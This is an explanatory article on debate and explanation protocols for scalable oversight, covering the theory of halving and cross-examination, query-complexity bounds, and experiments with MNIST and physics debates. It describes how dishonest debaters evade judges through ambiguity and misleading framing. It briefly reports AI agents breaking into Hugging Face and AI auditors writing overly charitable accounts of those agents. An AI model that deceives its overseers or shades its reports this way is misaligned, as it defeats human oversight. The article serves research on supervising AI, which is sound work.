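# How debate and explanation protocols let people check an AI answer from a small part of its reasoning

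## Why a small part of an argument might be enough to judge the whole

Debate and explanation protocols are procedures for checking an AI model's answer without reading the whole argument for it. A person reads one small part of the argument, such as a single step or a quotation, and uses it to decide whether to accept the answer. The protocols differ mainly in whether an opposing model, the reader or a random draw selects that part. They belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

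Part of the difficulty is length. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right, and only people can judge whether it is. To train the model on ordinary feedback, an expert would have to read a whole contract for each training example. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, describe a model that goes through hundreds of pages of a company's records and gives a yes or no for each law the company may have broken. The answer would be short, but anyone who wanted to confirm it would have to read the records.

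In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR, an independent evaluator, had to work out what they had done. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Semafor put the total at the equivalent of roughly 10,000 novels. The volume of AI-written code presents a similar, if less dramatic, problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume could overwhelm human review long before the content becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

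### Who takes part, and what counts as success

The judge is the person or model that decides whether the answer is correct. Experimenters often use a weaker language model because it is cheaper and faster than a person. The slice is the part of an argument, transcript or source that the judge reads or checks before deciding. A debater is a model that argues for or against an answer before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced this form of debate, with two models arguing against each other before a human judge. A critic is a model that checks whether another model's answer is wrong, and where.

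To test whether opposition helps, experimenters need a comparison without it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced the usual one, consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but nobody opposes it. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede this about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

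In the mathematical work, the verifier plays much the same role as the judge, and a prover is a powerful, untrusted party that tries to convince the verifier. There is no formula for whether a contract clause is fair, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a human-judgment oracle to the model, a black box that stands in for a person and answers small questions. Each answer counts as one query and represents somebody's time, so a good protocol makes few queries. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, competition between two provers lets the verifier check a contract of any length with a fixed number of queries.

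In that model the person is the oracle, whose answers define what is correct, so the person cannot be wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead treats the person as a verifier who may misread an entry or get tired.

Researchers want a protocol to be both sound and complete. It is sound if the judge accepts a wrong answer only with small probability, whatever the dishonest party does. It is complete if the judge accepts a right answer, honestly defended, with high probability. A judge could achieve soundness alone by rejecting every answer, or completeness alone by accepting every answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the judge to accept right answers with probability above one half and wrong answers with probability below one half, with a fixed gap between the two probabilities. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens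 the gap.

### One faulty step in a thousand

Suppose a model answers a question with a derivation of 1,000 steps. Only step 618 is faulty, but it makes the final answer wrong. The judge has time to read ten steps.

If a judge picks ten steps at random from a 1,000-step argument whose one fault is at step 618, the chance of picking that step is 1%. The judge would have to read 500 steps for an even chance of finding the fault, and 950 for a 95% chance. But if an honest opponent knows where the fault is and points to step 618, the judge can settle the matter by reading that one step.

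The rule "read ten random steps and accept unless one is bad" has perfect completeness if the judge never faults a correct step, but it has almost no soundness, since it accepts this wrong answer 99% of the time.

Judges make mistakes, so even a judge with plenty of time has a reason to check only a small part of an argument. Suppose a judge wrongly faults one sound step in a hundred, independently each time. A flawless derivation would then pass ten checks about 90% of the time, but pass 500 checks less than 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues include this trade-off in their model, where each extra check guards against false claims but also gives the judge another chance to reject a true one.

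One advantage of random reading is that it relies on nobody's goodwill. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements, an organizer who checks one at random will catch a bad schedule with probability at least 1/*J*, however cleverly the model answers. Asking whether Lee can attend both the keynote at 10:00 and the panel at 10:15 would expose the conflict immediately, but no theorem guarantees that anybody will ask. Random reading works much better when a wrong answer needs many errors. If 100 of the thousand steps were faulty, ten random readings would find at least one error about 65% of the time. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, rely on computations of this kind, where a few wrong judgments cannot change the result.

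There is a cheaper-looking option, which is to have the model summarize its own derivation in ten lines. The judge reads ten lines either way, but now the model decides what goes into them, and it can leave out step 618. Every line of the summary may be true. The chance of finding the fault is then whatever the model makes it, possibly zero, and the model needn't be dishonest for this to happen: if it failed to notice the fault while writing the derivation, it may well not notice it while summarizing. (Whether an explanation even describes how the model reached its answer is a separate problem.)

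Having a different model write the summary doesn't automatically help. METR used AI agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts and, according to Semafor, found that they sometimes took on the perspective of the agents under investigation and wrote overly charitable accounts. One of them failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. AI help doesn't always make people more alert either. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study in which people caught 36.7% of an AI's errors alone and 20.6% with AI help.

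### Four conditions

The pointer to step 618 worked so well because the example assumed everything it needed. Spelled out, the assumptions are these:

1. A wrong answer must produce an error in some small part of the argument.
2. Someone must be able to find that part, and motivated to find it.
3. The judge must judge that part correctly.
4. The verdict on the part must settle the verdict on the answer.

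A protocol can meet three of these and still be useless.

Checking a small part of an argument can reveal an error only if some part contains it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a key limitation of their theorems is that the models must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that careful people could judge, given enough time. A model that makes good forecasts because it has learned from millions of past cases may have no such reasoning to write out. Omissions are also a problem, because an argument can fail even when every sentence in it is true. For example, a travel plan can fail because it doesn't mention that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. An opponent can still help by adding the missing fact, but then the part people check comes from the objection rather than the original argument.

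Irving and colleagues rely on an opposing model to find the part that matters. Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. Chen and colleagues are skeptical. They point out that debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them has to be truthful. They worry most about truthfulness, which seems fair, since people want oversight when they don't know which model to trust. Ability is also a concern, because a second copy of the same model may share the blind spot that produced step 618. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study of code and logic problems, recommends checking that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones before using debate to produce training rewards.

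The same study examines whether the judge checks a critique or takes the critic's word for it. A judge who takes the critic's word has not judged that part of the argument. Such mistakes may do a lot of harm in training, where a model learns from the verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) construct learning problems in which a model with a perfect judge would make at most *d* mistakes before learning the right answers. If the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong, every possible learner makes at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the model is normally shown the true label after each guess, *k* corrupted labels add about *k* mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly than *k*. The debate result concerns specially constructed worst cases, so it doesn't estimate what happens in practice. It does show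 that a judge who is wrong 2% of the time won't necessarily produce a model that is wrong about 2% of the time.

Finding an error in one part of an argument doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, even though any argument for a wrong answer must contain an error. Many derivations contain a real mistake and still reach the right answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, when they trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. Their judge decides whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. In one version of the critic's instructions, they tell it to confirm correct solutions and to raise only flaws that matter.

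Whether a small part of an argument is enough to judge the whole depends largely on the decomposition, which is how a claim is divided into sub-claims and the rule for deriving the claim's truth from theirs. If every sub-claim must hold, one false sub-claim makes the whole claim false, but if the answer rests on several independent reasons, refuting one of them may not change the conclusion.

Finding one step of a 1,000-step argument sound is little evidence that the other 999 are sound, unless a capable, diligent opponent chose that step as the weakest available. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about the best opening move, although the full reason it is best lies in all the games they might have played.

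### What the judge is missing

Experiments on these protocols need a judge who is at a disadvantage relative to the models. The disadvantage can be an information gap, where the model has access to evidence that the judge doesn't, or a capability gap, where both have the same material but the judge is less able to evaluate it.

The distinction matters because a slice does different work in the two cases. Where the gap is one of information, a genuine quotation closes part of it directly: the judge could not see the sentence, and now can. Where the gap is one of capability, pointing to step 618 helps only if that step is easier to assess than the derivation as a whole. If it applies a theorem the judge has never heard of, the judge ends up staring at the right line and no wiser. (A judge who could follow all 1,000 steps but will never have the time is in something closer to the first position,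 I-haven't-seen-it rather than I-don't-get-it.)

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy in 2024, using language models in every role, across nine tasks and about five million model calls. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy throughout. In the tasks with an information gap, the debaters had an article that the judge never saw, and a tool confirmed that their quotations came from it. Debate made the judge more accurate than when it answered without the article, but no more accurate than when it was given the article. In the tasks without an information gap, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage over answering alone, or none.

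Good results from hidden-article experiments therefore don't automatically carry over to the case that worries people most, in which a model is better at the subject than its judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticizes most positive findings on debate for coming from settings where the judge cannot consult the source material, a barrier it calls artificial. That criticism is fair when the concern is a gap in capability. It applies less to the METR investigators, who could have read any of the text they had to judge but not all of it, because it was as long as 10,000 novels.

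### Use so far

Most of this remains research. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there is "no documented case" of frontier AI laboratories using such scalable oversight protocols in production. Google DeepMind has trained a fairly capable model by debate, but only as an experiment. In the 2026 mathematics study, Kenton and colleagues used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with a weaker model as judge. They chose problems with known answers so that they could measure how often the judge was fooled.

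The nearest thing to everyday use of these protocols is an AI critic for computer code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that examines every code change proposed inside OpenAI and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 outside changes a day. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Authors alter the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on changes that people wrote. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz presented the system as "scalable oversight in practice".

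Whether this contradicts the October 2026 statement depends on how much we require of a protocol. A developer who follows up a comment is checking a small part that a critic picked out, which is the basic idea. But the reviewer has no opponent, and it is the same underlying model as the generator. OpenAI also accepted missing some real faults to reduce false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many. A comment gives the developer something definite to check, while a lack of comments is much weaker evidence, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

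## Debates that end in one small check

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model wins and the other loses. Nobody assigns them sides, so they may give the same answer. The debating is mainly for training. Once the models play well, a user can take the opening answer to a question without running the rest of the debate.

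"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If it ended as soon as the judge felt ready to decide, it could end after any of these statements, with the judge picking the wrong place.

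### One path through the tree

The possible arguments about whether to vacation in Bali or Alaska form a tree. Bali's beaches and Alaska's mild summers are separate branches, and every objection on a branch has its own replies. The full case for the best answer depends on the whole tree, which is far too big to read. A debate follows one path through it. If both debaters choose their strongest reply at every turn, the judge only has to settle the claim at the end of the path.

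Some of the resulting rules would be odd in ordinary conversation. If Alice switches to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice of all, because she has conceded that Bali beats her original answer. Alice can also beat Bob by refuting just one of his points, however many others he made. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges will find this hard to accept. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the moving one. But if Alice had to answer every point, the judge would have to read the whole tree of arguments.

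### Halving a long computation

Some arguments, such as long calculations, run in sequence rather than branching like a tree, so it isn't obvious that a judge could skip the middle. To make that possible, Alice states the result of the first half and Bob chooses which half to examine.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. They are interested in enormous ranges, but the procedure is the same for the numbers from 1 to 16, which include six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many of the seven are in each half of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice then splits that half and its count in the same way.

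| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge knows that 9 is 3 × 3, so Bob wins. Apart from that one test, the judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up at each division. Alice had to put the extra prime in one of the halves, because correct counts for both would have added up to the correct total rather than her false one. Each additional round doubles the range, so a hundred rounds could settle a dispute about roughly 10³⁰ numbers, and the judge would still test only one of them.

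The same procedure works for any step-by-step computation whose intermediate states are short enough to write down. Alice claims that the computation reaches a certain final state. She states where it stood halfway, Bob picks a half to dispute, and they repeat this on that half until only a single step remains, which the judge checks. If Alice's claim is false, at least one half of her account must be wrong, because two correct halves would lead to the correct final state. Bob can therefore pick a false half every time, down to the last step. If her claim is true and she reports every state truthfully, both halves are true each time, and Bob loses whichever he picks.

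In the earlier 1,000-step derivation, Alice would report her intermediate result after steps 500, 750, 625, 562, 593, 609, 617, 621, 619 and 618. After Bob's tenth choice, the judge would have to check only step 618.

Ten rounds of halving narrow a dispute about a thousand steps to a single step, and the same method works for computations too long for anyone to write out. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size *n*, such as n² or n³. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so it can run for about 2ᵐ steps before it has to repeat itself. But *m* halvings narrow a dispute about that whole run to one step, and the judge needs only polynomial time to follow the halvings and check the step. This is the idea behind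 the main theorem of Irving and colleagues: for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play produces the right answer.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei compare debate with simpler kinds of supervision. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer questions in the class P. If a model proposes a solution and the judge checks it, together they can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Each further exchange between opponents adds a level to this hierarchy, and letting the number of exchanges grow with the size of the question leads to PSPACE. The mathematics long predates the AI proposal. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits it to Chandra and Stockmeyer, who published it in 1976. Irving, Christiano and Amodei added the suggestion that a person could be the judge and that training could produce the players.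 They call the complexity classes an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### Recognizing a digit from a few pixels

The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that never saw a whole image. Irving and colleagues had trained it to recognize digits from a few nonzero, or inked, pixels. It identified 48.2% of digits from four randomly chosen pixels and 59.4% from six.

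The two debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a nonzero pixel to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't falsify them. The debater whose digit got the higher score from the judge won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei used a search program to play the game rather than training networks to do it. Before each move, the program ran 10,000 trial continuations and tested them on the judge itself, so these debaters knew exactly how their judge would react, which real debaters would not.

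| Pixels the judge sees | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, debate without naming the lie | Accuracy, debate with the lie named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the improvement at four pixels depended on making the liar name a digit before the first move. When the liar didn't have to, the judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. If the image is a 5 and the liar has claimed an 8, the honest debater only has to find pixels that distinguish the two. Without that commitment, the honest debater has to rule out nine digits with the same few pixels. The scoring partly offset this advantage, because the experimenters played all nine possible lies against every image and counted the image as lost if any of them succeeded.

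The honest debater also did better when moving second. With four pixels and no commitment, it won 68.4% of games when the liar moved first and 51.0% when the liar moved second. Commitment reduced that difference to about three percentage points.

The lies that worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8. This is probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels. The best evidence that a digit isn't an 8 may be a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the honest debater couldn't reveal one.

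These results are fairly good evidence that two opponents select more useful pixels than chance does. They show little about the tree or the halving game, because there were no claims and counterclaims, and the judge weighed all the pixels together instead of settling one final claim. The judge's only disadvantage was also that it had less information than the debaters.

A second game, which people played informally on a prototype website, was closer to the theory. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. They argued in words, and each could reveal one pixel during the whole debate. Alice might say that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the color of one spot,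 which Alice can reveal. Often she doesn't need to, because Bob could use his own pixel to expose a false statement about a color, and if he doesn't, he in effect admits that the statement is true. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" in this game if the players knew what they were doing, but they left formal tests for later.

### Cross-examination

In the halving game, Alice reveals her computation a piece at a time and can decide where to put the error as she goes. Cross-examination prevents this, much as naming the digit did in the MNIST game. Alice writes out every step in advance, Bob names one step, and the judge checks only that step.

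Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) define cross-examination somewhat more broadly. The judge may look up selected parts of the transcript instead of reading all of it, and the participants may also question separate copies of a debater, which cannot communicate with each other. Such copies are easy to make with a language model, since one can delete the later messages from its context and ask again.

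The copies help Bob challenge ambiguous claims. Suppose a company had eight late deliveries last year, one of them in June, and Alice says there were nine. She divides them into five "from January to June" and four "from June to December". Both counts are correct if each includes June, so Bob can't win by disputing either half. If he complains about the overlap, Alice can say she meant to count June only once, and hope the judge has lost track of which half it belonged to. A copy of Alice that doesn't know which half is under attack has to say where June belongs. Whatever it answers, Bob can then point to a false count or show that the two copies disagree.

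If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this kind of cross-examination expands the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute that result to work from 2020. In 2023 they used the idea for a more practical goal: the judge should do much less work than the debaters, and the debaters should do little more work than it takes to solve the problem.

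In both halving and cross-examination, the judge asks for only a fixed number of human judgments, but halving requires the judge to read much more. In each round of halving, the judge reads the computer's state halfway through the disputed steps, and a state can be as large as the computer's memory. For a million-step computation with 10,000 bits of memory, that comes to about 20 states, or 200,000 bits. In cross-examination, the judge reads only the number of a step, which takes 20 bits, and the few bits that the step involves.

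### How few bits the judge can read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little the verifier needs to read. They represent a yes-or-no problem as a function *f* that takes *n* input bits and gives 0 or 1. One prover argues that the value is 0 and the other that it is 1, and they write messages in turn. The verifier then reads bits of the input or the messages, and can choose each bit based on what it has already read. Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits the verifier must read for an honest prover to always win, whatever the other prover does. (A query here means reading one bit, whereas with the human-judgment oracle it meant a question put to a person.) Message length doesn't count, so the provers may write as much as they like.

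The main tool is a circuit that computes *f*. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs a single bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is.

For example, a circuit might have three gates. Gate 1 computes the AND of the first two input bits, gate 2 computes the AND of the last two, and gate 3 computes the OR of those results. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the gates produce 1, 0 and 1, so the right answer is 1. Alice says it is 0 and has to write down a value for every gate. If she reports gates 1 and 2 truthfully and writes 0 for gate 3, Bob names gate 3, and the verifier sees that the OR of 1 and 0 cannot be 0. If she writes 0 for gate 1 instead, 0 at gate 3 is consistent with her other values. Bob then names gate 1, and the verifier looks up its two input bits and finds that both are 1, so gate 1 must be 1.

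The general proof uses the same argument for a bigger circuit. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate. The verifier decides for Bob if that gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if Bob named the final gate and Alice wrote a 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins. If the right answer is 0, an honest Alice writes the correct value for every gate and wins whichever one Bob names. If the right answer is 1, either Alice has written a 1 at the final gate or at least one gate fails the check. This is because the circuit starts from the real input, so if every gate's value followed from its inputs, all the values would be correct, including the final 1.

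For a circuit of *s* gates, the verifier reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, one bit for Alice's value at that gate, and two bits for the gate's inputs. The total is log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates.

Bob's help matters here for the same reason it did with step 618. Once Alice has given a false value for one gate, she can work out all the later values correctly from it, so as few as one of the 1,024 gates may fail the check.

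The provers can also walk through the circuit from the final gate toward the input, much as in the 2018 game. At an AND gate that should be 0, the prover defending 0 points to an input that is 0. At an OR gate that should be 1, the other prover points to an input that is 1. The walk ends at a bit of the circuit's input. The verifier reads the whole path, so the number of bits it reads is the depth of the circuit (the longest chain of gates) plus one. This works better for shallow circuits than for deep ones. For a circuit of a million gates and depth 1,000, the verifier reads 1,001 bits in the walk, compared with 23 in cross-examination.

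If *f* depends on all *n* of its input bits, the verifier must read more than log *n* bits. Take parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, so changing any bit changes the answer. A verifier who reads ten bits starts in one place, then looks in one of two places depending on what it read, then one of four, and so on, for a total of 1,023 possible places. If the input has 1,024 bits, there is at least one that the verifier would never look at in any debate. Changing that bit changes the right answer but not how the verifier would judge any debate, so whichever prover could force a win before still can, and ten bits are too few. The cross-examination argument works for any gate with two inputs, and 1,023 gates that test whether two bits differ can compute the parity of 1,024 bits, so 13 bits are enough. The minimum for 1,024 bits is therefore between 11 and 13.

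Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that randomness wouldn't help much. A verifier who chooses at random where to look, and makes a mistake at most a third of the time, still needs to read at least log *n* − 3 bits. This seems to contradict a result that Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995). They describe a voter who is too busy to hear more than a few random sound bites of a debate between two candidates. With the right debate format, the voter can work out who won, and the number of bits the voter needs doesn't grow with the length of the question.

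The two papers count different work. The busy voter knows the whole question, so only listening to the debate counts, while the 2026 definition also counts reading the question. The candidates have to encode their statements so that two different statements differ in many places, which gives random sampling a fair chance of exposing a lie. This construction relies on the PCP theorem, a result about checking proofs by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that the theorem fails for computations that consult a black box, such as a person's judgment, but an opponent who names the faulty step is still useful in those cases.

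### From small circuits to PSPACE

Cross-examination alone handles functions with small circuits. Many PSPACE problems may not have small circuits, and Alice cannot feasibly write out 2ᵐ steps. The main theorem of the 2026 paper handles these problems by combining the two games. First the provers hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length, for example by halving. A polynomial-time verifier would then read the whole debate and work out who won. Instead, Alice writes out that verifier's calculation gate by gate, and Bob names a gate. If the calculation takes *s* gates, the new verifier reads log *s* + 3 bits. Since *s* is polynomial in *n*, this is at most a constant multiple of log *n*, written O(log *n*).

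Repeating the trick, with Alice writing out each new verifier's calculation, can't always reduce the reading to almost nothing. A verifier who reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2ℓ gates if its rule is simple, but up to 2 to the power ℓ if it is not. With a circuit of that maximum size, another round of cross-examination would leave the verifier reading ℓ + 3 bits, three more than before.

Conversely, any problem that a verifier can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits of a debate is in PSPACE/poly, so the two classes are the same. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with "advice", a polynomial-length text that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The proof first removes the rounds of debate that the verifier would never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A later statement might respond to a removed round, but an honest prover can imagine a reply from the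 opponent and continue from there. Because the verifier reads so few bits, it has only polynomially many places to look, so a table of its entire behavior can serve as the advice.

### Twenty queries for a million bits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude from these results that, for an input of a million bits, verification takes "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". The base-2 logarithm of a million is 19.9, so 20 is roughly the minimum for a function that depends on its whole input. But the number of queries their protocol requires depends on the size of the circuit.

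| Gates in the circuit, for *n* = 1,000,000 | Bits for the address | Bits for the contents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| *n*² | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| *n*³ | 60 | 3 | 63 |

Each additional power of *n* adds about 20 bits, and the notation O(log *n*) leaves out this factor. For PSPACE problems, the relevant circuit is the one that judges the preliminary debate. Drucker notes that a problem solvable with *m* bits of memory has a debate whose judging circuit has about *m*² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the memory is as large as the million-bit input, the verifier needs at least about 43 bits, so 20 is too low as a general guarantee.

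However, nobody has shown that a specific, practically interesting problem needs the larger numbers of queries, because doing so would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If a particular problem in NP required at least log *n* + 6 queries, which is 26 for a million bits, then by the log *s* + 3 bound every circuit for that problem would have at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues could cite for such problems is about 5*n*. In their view, either all efficiently solvable problems need remarkably few queries, or debate offers a new way to prove that some problems need large circuits.

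For a human judge, the difference between 20 and 63 bits hardly matters. Sixty-three bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text, and 60 of them encode a very large step number. The judge's time goes into reading the step's contents, which in a real argument would be a statement and the two earlier statements it rests on. Reading these takes as long in a huge argument as in a small one, so the 2023 result, which is measured in human judgments rather than bits, is probably the better guide to how much human time a debate would take.

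The debaters' work does grow with the size of the circuit. A circuit of *n*³ gates with a million-bit input has 10¹⁸ gates, so Alice would have to write 125 petabytes, and Bob would have to find the faulty bit in them.

### What the proofs assume about steps, judges and debaters

Anyone who knows a logic gate's type and its two inputs can work out its correct output without looking at the rest of the circuit. Few steps in a written argument can be checked so exactly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice is told to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, but no exact rule determines which studies those are. Their protocol defines this step by human judgment, so Alice has to state how likely a person would be to agree that a given study is flawed. If she says three in four and Bob objects, human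 raters look at that study, and she wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

Randomness causes a related problem, which Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018. If each step of a simulation includes some random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise herself, so that each step looks plausible but the overall outcome is wildly improbable. Bob can't win by naming a step, because no step is wrong. The 2023 protocol deals with this by making every random number the sum of two numbers, one from each side, chosen without seeing the other's, so neither side can control the result.

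The theorem about PSPACE/poly requires Alice to write out the verifier's calculation gate by gate, which she can do only if she knows how the verifier reaches its decisions. No one has a circuit for how a person makes decisions, and a large language model acting as judge is nearly as opaque to the debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both cases as open problems. They ask whether opaque verifiers need more queries, and how questions about human values would affect the total.

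In the proofs, the judge never misreads anything. In the example with 1,024 gates, a judge who misreads each bit with probability 1% would get all 13 bits right about 88% of the time. With 63 bits, this falls to 53%. The mistakes mostly favor the liar. A judge who misreads the address checks a different gate and finds it correct, so Alice wins whether she has been honest or has given a single false value.

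Misread addresses would be easy to prevent, for instance by having the judge read them twice, but human judges have worse failings. Irving and colleagues mention belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right, and suggest taking the majority vote of several judges. They also imagine a proof thousands of pages long in which Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, which uses terms the judge doesn't know. A person can sometimes check an inference without knowing its terms, by attending only to its logical form, but they expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on this, and that unease is hard to avoid. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can still work when the human answers are wrong for some limited set of questions or for a random selection of questions.

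The results also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They don't need it for an ordinary circuit of manageable size, because Bob can run the circuit himself and name the first gate where his value differs from Alice's. But in the PSPACE results, an honest Alice may have to know the state of a computation after 2ᵐ⁻¹ steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the 2018 protocol as one for computationally unbounded provers. If the debaters are weaker, Bob may be sure that an argument is wrong without knowing which step to name, and later protocols avoid this only for restricted classes of problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know whether O(log *n*) queries are still enough when the debaters have limited computing power, or whether debates between language models follow the logarithmic pattern.

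## Arguments whose error nobody can locate

In the halving game, Bob wins because he always knows which half of Alice's account is false. A debater with limited time and computing power often won't know that. In 2019 and 2020 a team at OpenAI ran debates with people in every role, and this was the problem they couldn't fix by changing the rules.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first tests in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). People who understood physics stood in for capable models, and people who knew much less physics judged their debates. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong answer using any tactic that worked. The aim was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The judges could read the question as well as anyone but lacked the capability to solve it.

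### Icebergs and evasive debaters

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most people. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that much water. The team avoided questions whose answer was known only from observation. They had trouble with one about slinkies, where videos showed clearly what happens but none of the debaters could explain why.

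At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers hired online judged the result. The debates were unreliable, and they stayed unreliable when the team, suspecting careless judging, tried smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters could avoid giving a clear answer. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, the opponent asked what "density varying" meant and then raised a new question. Other dishonest arguments divided the problem in a misleading way, so that every claim was true within that framework but the conclusion was wrong.

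Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced rounds. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last round. This made evasion harder, but the 250-character limit on each argument made ambiguity a serious problem.

One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it includes the air bubble, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater switched to whichever meaning defended the step under attack. Cross-examination was introduced to prevent this. Ideally, the opponent would question a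 copy of the debater, but people can't be copied, so the debaters instead went back to the round where the term first appeared whenever an answer surprised the opponent.

By the end of 2020 the team had a rule for each of the tricks below.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers | Rounds of short claims, with one objection carried forward |
| Making true claims that together mislead | An extra question in each round: given these claims, which answer is better? |
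| Changing what a term means | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same question forever | A small charge, in points, for choosing the next subject |
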